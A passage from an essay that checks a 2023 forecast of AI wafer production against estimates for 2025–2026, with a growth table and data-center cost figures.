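A forecast from the previous year erred in the other direction. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered whether the world could make enough chips for AI to do most human work. They estimated that Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year for its data center chips in early 2023, around 0.5 percent of the world's most advanced production. They then estimated the odds of reaching each of several levels of yearly AI wafer production that might be needed after 15 years. These odds assumed that researchers had already solved the software problems, giving companies a strong reason to build fabs.

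AI wafer production has since grown much faster than in most of their cases. Epoch AI estimates that AI processors used 12 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2025, which implies about 400,000 wafers. If production grew 82 percent in 2026, the average yearly rate that TSMC reports for 2022 to 2026, it would reach about 730,000. The last column shows how fast production would have to grow from there.

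| AI wafers per year by 2038 | Yearly growth needed from 2023 | Odds given in 2023 | Yearly growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17% | 90% | already reached |
| 2 million | 36% | 50% | 9% |
| 20 million | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| 200 million | 85% | 5% | 60% |

Production passed the 200,000 level more than a decade early, and reaching 2 million now requires only modest growth. By Patel's broader count, the 30 gigawatts of 2026 already require 1.8 million logic wafers. The starting figure of 20,000 was probably too low, which exaggerates the growth since 2023. TSMC's elevenfold increase from 2022 to 2026 implies about 66,000 AI wafers in 2022, though that figure includes chips from Nvidia's competitors.

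Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw how production could grow so quickly, noting that Nvidia could in theory get 100 times as many wafers if chipmakers stopped making phone and laptop chips. Taking a larger share of existing capacity has been the biggest source of growth so far, but the next tenfold increase will need many more new fabs than the last one did.

They also underestimated how much money companies would find. They wrote that power plants for 100 gigawatts could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made." Three years later, companies are spending about that much on AI in a single year.

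Doubts about the highest production levels are better founded, and the cost of data centers is a stronger reason for them than the difficulty of building fabs. At Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, 20 million wafers a year would supply about 330 gigawatts of AI systems. The servers would cost $16 trillion, or 13 percent of 2026 world output. Two hundred million wafers a year would require $164 trillion of servers annually, which is more than the whole world produces. The world could finance that only if the cost per gigawatt fell far enough or the economy grew far larger.
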